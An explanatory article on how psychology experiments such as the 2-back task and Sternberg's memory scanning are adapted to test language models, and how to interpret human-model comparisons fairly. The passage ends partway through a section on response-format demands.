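# Comparing language models with people on cognitive-psychology experiments: fair tests, human-like patterns and cost

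## How a psychology experiment is turned into a test for a language model

Cognitive psychologists study memory, attention, reasoning and choice, usually by giving people small, tightly controlled tasks and recording their answers, mistakes and response times. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many psychological tasks consist of words, letters or numbers, so researchers can also give them to a language model as text. Many have done so since about 2022 to learn what the models can do and whether their successes and failures resemble those of people.

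A transplanted experiment is a psychology experiment rewritten as text for a language model. Rewriting the task is easier than interpreting the results. Psychologists designed these tasks to draw conclusions about processes that nobody can observe, and the designs rely on human traits, such as forgetting and taking time to press a key, that a model may not share.

### What a difference between conditions is evidence of

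To study mental steps they can't observe, such as comparing two letters in memory, experimenters build two versions of a task that differ in one controlled respect and compare the responses. The difference in responses is called the condition effect. If people respond more slowly when only the length of a memorised list has changed, then something that happens between question and answer depends on that length. A single score is much weaker evidence. Someone who gets 80 percent on a memory test may have forgotten a fifth of the items, misread the instructions, or kept hitting the wrong key. Misread instructions and wrong key presses tend to affect both conditions about equally, so they largely cancel out when the conditions are compared.

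The effect can be a difference in accuracy, in the kind of error, or in response time, which is how long a person takes from seeing an item to answering it. Timing is an old idea. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders (1868), in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The Speed of Mental Processes"), put electrodes on both feet of a volunteer, who had to answer a shock with the hand on the same side. In one version the volunteer knew beforehand which foot the shock would reach, and in the other the volunteer did not. The second version took about a fifteenth of a second longer, and Donders took this to be the time a person needs to recognise the side and choose the hand. With red and white lights in place of shocks, the extra step took 0.154 seconds on average across five people. (The slowest was Donders, at twice the age of the others.)

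Subtracting one time from another works only if the added step leaves everything else unchanged. Donders knew that such an assumption could fail, because he had criticised Hermann von Helmholtz's early measurements of nerve speed in people on similar grounds. Someone who enters a room by different doors on different errands is unlikely to take equally long each time to leave by a third. The same criticism applies to Donders's own subtraction. According to Sanders, in *Reaction Processes*, psychologists realised in the late 1960s that nobody had seriously tested it in experiments.

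Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, had by then found a way to avoid adding a step at all: he varied the amount of work within one. Eight students memorised between one and six digits and then pulled one of two levers to report whether a test digit had been in the list. They pulled the wrong lever on 1.3 percent of trials, so their accuracy revealed almost nothing. Their times rose along a straight line,

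$$\text{RT} \approx 397\ \text{ms} + 38\ \text{ms} \times s,$$

where $s$ is the number of digits in the list. Sternberg read the 38 milliseconds as the time for one comparison in memory, and the 397 as everything else, such as taking in the test digit and moving the lever.

Sternberg also compared the slopes of the lines for "yes" and "no" answers. A person who goes through the list and stops at the first match makes $s$ comparisons when the digit is absent but only $(s+1)/2$ on average when it is present, so the "yes" line should be half as steep as the "no" line. For lists of two to six digits, the two lines were equally steep, within the error of measurement. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list even after they have found the digit. Longer lists would also take longer if people made all the comparisons at once and answered when the slowest finished, so he needed a separate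 calculation to show that this slowdown would be too small to fit his data.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Language models and psychological sciences* describes training as predicting the next token from the text before it, across enormous quantities of text. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in the text so far and produces a score for every token the model could write next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

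All the text a model can use at one time has to fit into its context window, whose size is measured in tokens. Text does not fade while it is in the window. The network uses earlier text through a mechanism called attention. As Gong (2026) explains in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, attention gives every earlier position a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of what the positions contain.

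How the program picks a token depends on a setting called the temperature, $T$. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the program picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "m" with a score of 2 and "-" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the program picks "m" 73 percent of the time, and at 0.5 it picks "m" 88 percent of the time. At 0, by convention, it always picks the token with the highest score. A researcher can therefore set the temperature to 0 to get nearly the same answer to a question on every run, or set it to 1 and ask repeatedly to see how the answers vary.

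Sternberg's experiment is hard to repeat with an ordinary language model because the model answers at once. If the answer is a single token, the model produces it in one forward pass, through the same number of layers whether the item is easy or hard. Some questions still require more than one step. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) mentions the example of completing a sentence about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono within a single pass, so an experimenter has no pause to time.

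Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. Each token in the trace requires another forward pass, and later passes can use that token as input. The length of the trace, and therefore the amount of computation, can vary from item to item, so some researchers count reasoning tokens as a measure of effort.

### The 2-back task, from screen to text

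The n-back task is a standard test of working memory, which people use to keep a phone number in their head while looking for a pen. People watch a stream of letters and report whether each one matches the letter $n$ places earlier. Here is a short sequence for $n = 2$.

| Position | Letter | Letter two places earlier | Correct answer | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | no match | start of sequence |
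| 2 | T | none | no match | start of sequence |
| 3 | K | K | match | match |
| 4 | R | T | no match | ordinary non-match |
| 5 | R | K | no match | lure (repeats the letter one place back) |
| 6 | F | R | no match | ordinary non-match |
| 7 | D | R | no match | ordinary non-match |
| 8 | R | F | no match | lure (repeats the letter three places back) |
| 9 | D | D | match | match |

Answering "match" at position 3 or 9 is a hit, and failing to do so is a miss. Answering "match" anywhere else is a false alarm. A lure is a letter that appeared recently, but at the wrong distance. Someone who answers "match" at position 8 has evidently remembered the R but not its position. A false alarm at position 6 can't have that cause, because no F has appeared before. *The Relationship of Anxiety and Stress With Working Memory Performance* includes lures to keep people from relying on a vague sense that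 a letter is familiar. Lures also provide a condition effect. The correct answer is the same for lures and ordinary non-matches, but only lures repeat a recent letter, so the difference between their false-alarm rates measures how much a recent repetition interferes.

To combine hits and false alarms in one number, researchers use sensitivity, written $d'$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

$H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a normal curve. A hit rate of 80 percent with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent gives a $d'$ of about 1.7, and equal rates give 0. Accuracy alone can overstate a model's ability. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2023) used blocks of 24 letters with 8 matches. On such a block, a model that never answers "match" is right 67 percent of the time without distinguishing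 matches from non-matches.

People doing this task see only one letter at a time. In a typical set-up, from *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, each letter appeared for half a second, followed by a blank screen for three seconds. Participants pressed one key for a match and another for everything else. At that pace, the nine letters in the table take about half a minute. People usually practise first. In *A Latent Factor Analysis of Working Memory Measures Using Large-Scale Data*, participants did a twelve-item practice block up to three times, stopping once they got two of the four matches and half of all the items right.

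For a model, all of this has to become text. Gong, Wan and Wang gave ChatGPT a written instruction and then sent the letters one at a time as chat messages, each of which it had to answer with "m" for a match or "-" for no match. Gong's later study used a plainer layout, with one letter and its answer on each line. Filled in with the letters from the table, and with an instruction worded for this example, the text a model receives at position 8 looks like this:

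```
Write m if the letter is the same as the letter two places
earlier. Otherwise write -.

K -
T -
K m
R -
R -
F -
D -
R
```

The next token is the model's answer. It should be "-", and "m" would be a false alarm on a lure. Researchers still have small decisions to make at this stage. Gong put three solved sequences before the test sequence, and the earlier answers in the test sequence were always the correct ones. In the chat version, the model's own earlier answers stay in the text, including the wrong ones. Hu and Lewis had their models name both letters before answering. This shows which letter the model retrieved, but it also makes the model write out the comparison, which people doing the task at a keyboard never do.

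The largest change is that all the letters remain visible in the block. A person given the same text on paper could solve every item by looking two lines up. As Gong points out, a model does not need to hold the letters in a limited store, so when it fails, the error must come from finding the earlier letter or using it to decide. The test also removes the timing. Letters do not disappear after half a second and no deadline forces a guess, so the data contain no response times. The rule, the letters and the conditions remain, which is enough to compute a lure effect for a model and compare it with the human one, but the effect can no longer be evidence about forgetting.

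A detail kept from the human experiment may serve a different purpose in the model's version. Some human versions mix upper and lower case, and *Language and Memory Improvements following tDCS of Left Lateral Prefrontal Cortex* explains that this stops people from answering based on a fleeting visual image of the letter. A model that takes in text has no such image, but it receives "G" and "g" as two different tokens, so with mixed case it cannot just look for an identical token.

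### From twelve vignettes to hundreds of experiments

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022; journal version 2023) is an early and influential study of this kind. It tested GPT-3, a large model that answers immediately, with the temperature set to 0. The study began with twelve vignettes, which are short scenarios taken from well-known experiments. One was the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken, politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. The second option cannot be more likely than the first, yet people tend to choose it, and GPT-3 chose it too.

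GPT-3 answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly. All twelve answers counted as human-like, meaning that each was either correct or a mistake people commonly make. This standard is lenient, because even a random choice could often pass. Where a problem had only two options, one correct and one popular with people, Binz and Schulz added a third that was neither, but a random choice among the three would still pass two times in three. Chance alone is unlikely to produce twelve human-like answers out of twelve, but GPT-3's training data probably included these famous vignettes or something close to them, which is a more likely explanation than human-like thought.

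GPT-3's answers to slightly altered vignettes supported that suspicion. In one vignette, GPT-3 had to choose which of four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, to turn over to test the rule that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. It chose A and 7, the correct answer, which most people miss. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. In another vignette, 15 percent of a city's cabs are blue and the other 85 percent are green. When asked the probability that the cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20 percent.

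The researchers therefore turned to tasks that a program could generate afresh, which provide better evidence. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance but worse than people, and it showed three of the six biases they tested for. In a game of repeated choices between two options with unknown payoffs, people deliberately try the option they know less about when they have several turns left. GPT-3 earned good payoffs in this game but showed no sign of that strategy, so a model could evidently match people's scores while approaching the task differently. GPT-3 failed a causal reasoning task altogether.

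Soon after, Gong, Wan and Wang tested ChatGPT on the n-back task. They found that its sensitivity fell steeply from 1-back to 3-back, and they read this as a limit on working memory much like the human one. Hu and Lewis replied that the poor scores came at least partly from models misunderstanding the task or failing to stick to it. By 2026, studies had grown larger. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 54 models on 13 paradigms (standard set-ups, such as the n-back, that many studies share), and *CogGym* (2026) assembled 258 experiments from 100 published papers.

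Running more experiments does not settle how to interpret any one of them, and the 2-back example already raises three difficulties. The first is whether the test is fair. Ivanova (2023), in *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models*, advises researchers to give a model the instructions people need and to justify any departure from the human conditions. In the 2-back test, the letters stay visible to the model, which gives it an advantage that is hard to remove. The second difficulty is whether the pattern is human-like. A falling score is one resemblance, and false alarms concentrated on the same lures are a closer one. Ivanova warns that even equal success does not show that people and models solve a task in the same way. The third difficulty is how to compare the resources an answer takes. Sternberg's students took 38 milliseconds longer for each extra digit. A model's answer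 uses tokens, computing time and money, and it is far from obvious which of these, if any, corresponds to the 38 milliseconds.

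## What a comparison of answers can and cannot show: the theoretical arguments

A language model that scores badly on the 2-back task may be unable to pick out the letter two places back, or it may be able to do that but have failed because of something else in the test. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky called what a system is able to do its competence, and what it does on a given test its performance. English speakers who say "I swimmed yesterday" still know how to conjugate the verb. They also get lost in sentences with too many nested clauses because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. By contrast, someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the competence.

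### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Writing about neural networks that recognise images, Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compared people with machines had mostly neglected this distinction. People and networks work under different constraints, such as how sharply they see a picture and which answers they may give, so they can respond differently even when their underlying abilities are alike.

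Psychologists who study infants and animals have dealt with this problem for decades. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When experimenters tracked the babies' gaze instead, the babies looked longer at a floating object than at one resting on a surface. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, describe a similar case with dogs. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved it out of the dog's sight, left the reward in a new place and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Researchers later found that the dogs had been following the container, and on other tests dogs do seem to keep track of hidden objects.

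A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may be only because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His vocal tract couldn't explain that failure, so the result strengthened the case against chimpanzee language.

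Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison fairer, each with an example from vision. One is to give the machine human limits. Tiny alterations to a photograph, invisible to people, could make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the network, the alterations that still fooled it made the cat look doglike to people too, at least at a glance. Another is to give people the machine's limits. Networks that had to choose labels from a fixed list called certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. People given the same sort of list agreed with the networks more often than chance. The last is to give each side its own version of the task. Human accuracy drops suddenly when a patch cut from a photograph becomes too small. Network accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but the experimenters had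 selected those patches for people. On patches selected for networks, network accuracy also dropped suddenly.

One difference remained after all this. Nine networks of the time stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network learned nothing useful from a million. Differences in eyesight could not explain the gap, and neither could the list of labels, since there were only two. Firestone concluded that those networks lacked something people have. The networks are now old, but a failure is still stronger evidence of a real difference after someone has seriously tried to explain it in other ways.

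### Two ways to underrate a language model

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) extend this argument to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions, which avoids the question of whether a model "knows" anything. Conditions are fair if nothing unrelated to the ability interferes with it. They object that researchers treat a model's failures as evidence that it lacks an ability but don't treat its successes as evidence that it has one. They regard this difference in treatment, when it isn't justified, as a bias in favour of humans, and they describe two forms of it.

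They call the first "auxiliary oversight", which means overlooking that a model may have failed for some reason other than lacking the ability under test. Sometimes the reason is an auxiliary demand, an extra requirement of the test. Hu and Frank found that asking a model which sentence is grammatical can hide a sensitivity to grammar that shows in its word probabilities, and Lampinen found that a human advantage on nested sentences disappeared once the models got a few examples.

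It is not always clear which demands are extra. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that language models did as well as people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet and found that the models' scores fell. They concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and his colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions along an unfamiliar alphabet, which models of the time did badly without running a program. The disagreement is partly about what the word "analogy" covers. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as extra, or "auxiliary", if it lowers the score and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. Researchers can test whether counting lowers the score by giving the model a way to count and checking whether the scores recover. Whether counting is separate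 from analogy is a matter of definition, which researchers should settle before they see the results.

A model may also fail because it has had too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf tested a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". They take this to mean that the model had the competence all along. But a claim about competence is incomplete unless it states the resources allowed. It is more exact to say that the model can solve the problem with that much computation, just as many people can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads.

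The obstacle can also be inside the network. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It developed a general method, but for a while the answers it had memorised earlier interfered with its results on new problems.

This reasoning could easily be used to excuse any failure, since a model's defender can always suggest another hidden obstacle. Such a suggestion deserves attention if it comes with a prediction that performance will recover when the obstacle is removed. The fix also must not give away the answer. For example, a prompt that spells out each comparison in the 2-back task removes an auxiliary demand only if the test was not meant to measure the ability to make those comparisons unaided.

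The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, which means denying that a model has an ability because it works differently from a person. A model that had learned a general method of addition that no school teaches, for example, could still add. Their objection holds if the question is whether the model can add, but many researchers who adapt psychology experiments for models want to know whether a model adds the way people do. These researchers are not being chauvinist when they report a difference in mechanism, because that is what they set out to test.

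Comparisons may also overrate people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls it "anthropofabulation" to judge other creatures and machines against an inflated idea of human ability. A model that gets one logic puzzle in five wrong may look poor compared with an imaginary person who gets them all right.

### Passing a test without having the ability

Alongside the story of the dogs, Voudouris and colleagues describe the opposite danger, good performance without competence. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, but he was responding to cues his owner gave unknowingly. A student who cheats in an exam is a more familiar example. GPT-3, whose training data probably included the famous vignettes, may be another.

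The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme example of this possibility in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with it and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that opens with those three lines, and so on. Its answers would be as sensible as a person's, yet Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. Nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many conversations to store. But it only had to be possible in principle for Block to show that a system's intelligence depends on how it produces its behaviour and not on the behaviour alone.

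The table becomes practical for a small task. Suppose a 2-back test uses 20 different letters in sequences of 24. A table of whole sequences would need $20^{24}$ entries, or about $1.7 \times 10^{31}$. But the correct answer depends on only three letters, so a table of $20^3 = 8{,}000$ entries is enough for a perfect score after the first two positions. A table of all 160,000 runs of four letters could also imitate human mistakes. Its maker would store "match" for some of the runs in which a letter repeats at the wrong distance, matching the rate at which people give false alarms on such runs. So a table can produce a condition effect as well as a score without any forgetting or confusion.

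Such a table fails as soon as the test changes to 3-back, or uses words instead of letters. In a 2024 version of their article, Millière and Rathkopf say that a giant table of memorised sums would not amount to competence at addition because it could not be applied flexibly to new cases. Researchers therefore usually guard against this kind of success by testing with new items. These would expose any table that someone could actually build, but not Block's, which by definition already contains them.

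### Same answers and same algorithm

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, distinguished weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, as Block's machine and a human speaker do. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, which Block's machine and the speaker do not. In his view, a theory of the mind has to aim for strong equivalence. For example, we can't learn how a child carries the one from a computer that always adds correctly, because computers do arithmetic in binary.

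*Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of Pylyshyn's book *Computation and Cognition* (1984), argues that behaviour can help establish strong equivalence, even though weakly equivalent systems give the same answers by definition. A model of the process should produce the answer a person gives, while the time the person takes is a clue to how the process runs. A program that prints "match, 640 milliseconds" might fit the data perfectly, but it explains nothing if it merely calculated the 640 as a second answer, because the time should follow from the work the program does.

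Pylyshyn was interested in how the amount of work grows as a problem gets larger. Two machines can return the same entries from a stored list but differ in how many steps they need. One can go straight to an entry by its name, so it needs about as many steps for a long list as for a short one. The other is a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The steps it needs grow with the square of the number of entries, so a list ten times longer takes a hundred times as many steps.

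Total response time is uninformative because it depends on how fast the hardware is. The way response time grows as the task gets larger does not depend on hardware speed, so the method could in principle compare a brain with a computer chip. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, uses Sternberg's memory experiment as his main example. The increase of 38 milliseconds per digit reflects the speed of human hardware, so there is no reason to expect that figure in a machine. The evidence about the algorithm is that response time rises in a straight line with the number of digits, and that the slope is the same for "yes" and "no" answers.

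Pylyshyn regarded matching growth as necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient. Many sorting methods take a number of steps proportional to $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of items in the list. To tell these methods apart, an experimenter has to vary other things, such as how widely the items are spread or what order they start in. Even then, times alone may not be enough to identify the method. When another psychologist claimed that only a picture-like medium in the mind could explain how long people take to rotate a mental image, Pylyshyn (1979) answered that a model built from sentence-like descriptions could easily produce the same times.

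The method also depends on the assumption that time reflects the number of steps. A computer may be slow on one occasion because the arm of its disk drive had farther to travel, which has nothing to do with the algorithm. With people there is a subtler problem. Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues had volunteers memorise a map, picture it, focus on one place, and press a button once they could "see" another. The farther apart the places were, the longer it took, and many researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in something like space. Pylyshyn then had people imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another. Distance no longer made any difference. He concluded that Kosslyn's volunteers knew how long it takes to scan a real map and had acted that out. (Researchers disagree over whether a reasoning model's longer traces on harder problems are better evidence.)

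Pylyshyn made the same point with an imaginary box that puts out electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order is reversed. An engineer who looked for a circuit responsible for this would not find one. The box transmits English in Morse code, in which a double pulse is *i*, a single pulse is *e* and the longer pattern is *c*, so the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted German instead, the regularity would disappear even though the wiring was the same.

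A human-like pattern in a language model may come from its training text, just as the pulses in this example came from English spelling. That text contains the results of people's memory lapses, biases and shortcuts, along with textbooks that describe them. Pylyshyn's test suggests changing the content while leaving the system alone, to see whether the pattern persists.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues, more radically, that neither processing times nor people's reports of their own thinking can help choose between computational models unless each kind of state in the model corresponds to a kind of state in the brain. Pylyshyn had already conceded part of this, accepting that nothing guarantees that a given mental operation takes the same time whenever it occurs. If it does, that is an empirical finding, and confidence in it grows as different methods give consistent results.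 This seems a reasonable answer, but it means that the case for strong equivalence must be built gradually from several kinds of evidence. Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology* (2022) covers three of them: how difficulty grows, what errors people make, and which intermediate states they pass through.

### Why the inference does not run backwards

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how researchers move from a good fit to a claim about mechanism. Much of the writing they looked at, most of it about neural networks and brain data, seemed to assume that if a model's results correlate with human data, then the model does what humans do. They argue that the sound inference is the reverse, that if a model does what humans do, then its results will correlate with human data. Inferring from the correlation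 that the model does what humans do is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Similarly, rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because somebody may have washed a car.

Their own illustration is a pair of clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both show the time, but taking apart the one with the chip won't show how the clockwork runs. Philosophers call it multiple realizability when quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

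Guest and Martin also noticed that researchers apply the rule selectively. If correlation implied sameness, any clear difference from people should count against a model. Networks that called a panda a gibbon after an invisible change to the photograph clearly differed from people, yet researchers tended to conclude that the network needed different training or an extra component, or that the mistake was somewhat human after all. Such explanations can be reasonable, since the mistake in Firestone's cat example did turn out to be partly human. But a researcher who counts every match in favour of a model and explains away every mismatch is no longer testing the model.

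Few scientists would defend the backward rule if they saw it stated plainly. Most would say they meant a match as evidence, not proof. Guest and Martin accept that a word like "may" turns the claim into one about probability, but insist that the direction of the inference still matters. Probability theory has a standard way to keep that direction right.

### How much a match is worth

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two explanations of a model's behaviour. Either the model shares the human process, or it has only learned from human text. The observation changes the odds between them according to the rule

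$$\frac{P(\text{shared} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{text only} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{shared})}{P(\text{text only})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{shared})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{text only})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It contains only probabilities of the match given each explanation, which is the direction Guest and Martin say is sound. Suppose an effect appears in 90 percent of systems that share the human process and in 60 percent of systems that have only learned from human text. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a match moves even odds to 60:40, which is some evidence for a shared process, but not much. A researcher who started out giving a shared process a 10 percent chance would end up at about 14 percent.

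With the same invented numbers, a mismatch is much more informative than a match. The effect fails to appear in 10 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.25, so even odds of belonging to the first group drop to 20:80.

An unfair test makes a mismatch weaker evidence. Suppose confusing instructions hide the effect in half of the systems that would otherwise show it, in both groups. The rates fall to 45 and 30 percent. A match is still as informative as before, but a mismatch now has a ratio of 55/70 and hardly changes the odds. In these terms, Firestone's argument is that auxiliary demands make failures nearly worthless as evidence, and that a better test restores their value.

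| Finding | Rate if process is shared | Rate if only text is learned | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a shared process, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect appears | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Effect does not appear | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Effect appears, confusing test | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Effect does not appear, confusing test | 55% | 70% | 0.79 | 44% |
| A pattern that text rarely teaches appears | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |

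As the last row shows, evidence is stronger when it comes from patterns that a system would be unlikely to show without the human process. Particular wrong answers are better evidence than correct ones, which any able system gives. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will answer 52 − 17 with 45. If a model gave the same wrong answers on problem after problem, it would be hard to explain them as merely poor subtraction. Pylyshyn describes research that worked out detailed procedures from children's subtraction errors alone, without timing data.

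A match is also stronger evidence when the pattern is detailed. Almost any system that works through a list will take longer when the list grows, so a slowdown by itself has a ratio near 1. Equal slopes for "yes" and "no" answers are less likely to arise by accident. A match is also more informative if people have seldom written about the pattern. The Linda problem appears in many textbooks, but probably no text contains the false alarms people would make on a newly generated 2-back sequence. A model could still have learned from text a general habit that produces those false alarms, so the 60 percent would fall, but perhaps not to zero.

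Adding more effects to a comparison helps less than it appears to. Ten independent matches, each with a ratio of 1.5, would multiply to about 58. But if all ten biases appear in the same textbooks, a model that has learned one from text has probably learned the others, and the ten matches may provide little more evidence than the first. For large collections such as *CogGym*, the number of experiments therefore matters less than how many different explanations they rule out.

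Nobody knows the true percentages for any of these effects. People are the only systems known to use the human process, so researchers have to estimate the rates or argue about them. The second rate is easier to study because researchers can build or alter models and see how often the effect appears.

### Usefulness without the same process

Some researchers would say this is the wrong standard. In 1982 the vision researcher David Marr distinguished three questions about a system: what problem it solves, what algorithm it uses, and what physical parts carry out the algorithm. Studying a language model may help answer the first question about people even if it is misleading about the second. For instance, if a model trained only on text judges the similarity of objects much as people do, then text contains enough information for those judgments. That is worth knowing whether or not people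 get the information from text.

Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*, defend a more practical version. They argue that if a model's pattern of performance matches the human one, researchers can use the model to predict how people will respond to particular items, and that prediction matters more than explanation for this purpose. A psychologist could try a hundred versions of a questionnaire on a model and run only the promising ones with people. Each task where the model predicts well gives researchers more reason to trust it on the next one.

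Their conditions are that the rewritten task is still a reasonable version of the original and that there is a linking hypothesis, which is an assumption about what in the model corresponds to what in the person. Some studies, for example, assume that people read a word more slowly when the model gives it a low probability. Shah and Varma warn that such links can be so remote that it is unclear whether the model explains anything about the human data.

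A model that predicts people's behavior well is useful even if it doesn't share their algorithm, but it is hard to know where its predictions will fail. Two systems with different processes must behave differently in some situations, and their agreement so far doesn't show which ones. For example, GPT-3 would have been a fairly reliable predictor of people's payoffs in the game of repeated choices, but not of when they try the less familiar option.

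## Experiments on matching the task: instructions, practice, format and memory

In the sentence "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous", the verb "interrupts" has to agree with "boy", even though "actors" comes first and "daughters" is right before the verb. In 2021, Yair Lakretz and his colleagues tested people on Italian sentences with this structure, and in 2022 Lakretz and others tested language models on English versions. The models did worse than chance when the verb had to agree with a singular noun and the other two nouns were plural, as in this example. They seemed to handle nested grammar less reliably than people.

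*Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) pointed out that people and models had been tested differently. The people had instructions, 40 training trials and feedback after every answer, while the models had only the beginning of a sentence. Each procedure was normal in its own field, but the difference in scores could have come from the procedure as easily as from the ability to handle the grammar.

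### Two sentences of help

Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and a model with 7 billion. Both had been trained only to continue text. Lampinen gave each model a sentence up to the verb, compared the probabilities of "interrupts" and "interrupt", and counted the answer as correct if the right form was more probable. In some runs, a few grammatical sentences came first, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." These examples shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test sentences, and none were of the hardest type.

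| Who took the test | Help beforehand | Errors on the hardest type |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | none | 91.8% |
| Chinchilla | two example sentences | 19.2% |
| Chinchilla | eight example sentences | 15.8% |
| Smaller model | two example sentences | 24.6% |
| Smaller model | eight example sentences | 21.6% |
| People, first such sentence after training | instructions, 40 trials, feedback | 53.7% |

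Chinchilla's error rate was 91.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so it was choosing the plural verb almost every time. With two examples, it made fewer errors than people on every type of sentence, even counting people's answers from the whole experiment. The result depended on the examples. After one plain sentence and one nested one, Chinchilla only roughly equalled people on the hardest type.

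Lampinen then tested harder sentences than any the people had seen. Adding another plural noun at the start ("The people whom the actors that...") raised Chinchilla's error rate to 38.7 percent with eight examples, still below people's rate on the easier sentences. Adding two phrases after "daughters" raised it only to 19.5 percent. A model that relied mainly on nearby nouns should have made more errors with the added phrases, which were right next to the verb, than with the added noun at the start.

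The examples probably signaled to Chinchilla that careful, grammatical text was coming, rather than teaching it any grammar, because its errors also fell well below people's when none of the examples was nested. Chinchilla's training text included plenty of ungrammatical writing. Of 43 nested sentences that Lampinen found there and read, at least 7 contained clear grammatical errors. A written instruction to complete the sentences carefully made little difference, though Lampinen expects instructions to help more with models trained to follow them.

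This case weakens the assumption that confusion about a task lowers accuracy about equally in both conditions, and so cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other to measure a condition effect. Without examples, Chinchilla's error rate was 92 points higher on the hardest type than on sentences with three plural nouns, but with eight examples it was 16 points higher. Missing context can therefore inflate a condition effect. Without enough context to indicate what kind of text to produce, a model may default to a pattern such as preferring plural verbs, which causes the most errors where the right answer is hardest to work out.

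The human results also looked different on a second reading, because people did no better than guessing the first time they met the hardest type after training. Only 55 people finished the experiment, and each met that type five times. Their errors seemed to fall with repetition, but the sample was too small to be sure (p = 0.063). Lampinen also left some differences between the human and model tasks. The people read Italian and could wait until the end of the sentence to report an error, whereas the models read English and had to choose the next word at once.

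Chinchilla is several generations old, so its error rates don't describe current models. Later work has shown that examples don't fix every failure. In 2024 Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald gave models a few examples before asking whether a property of a category carries over to its members. The examples helped, but how much depended on the model and on whether a shortcut would give the wrong answer.

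### Asking for an answer and reading it from the probabilities

A model's score also depends on how it has to respond. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, started from research on children. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank predicted that a demanding response format would likewise lower the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones.

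They compared two ways of testing the same ability and called the difference in performance the demand gap. For tasks scored as right or wrong, they measured it in log odds:

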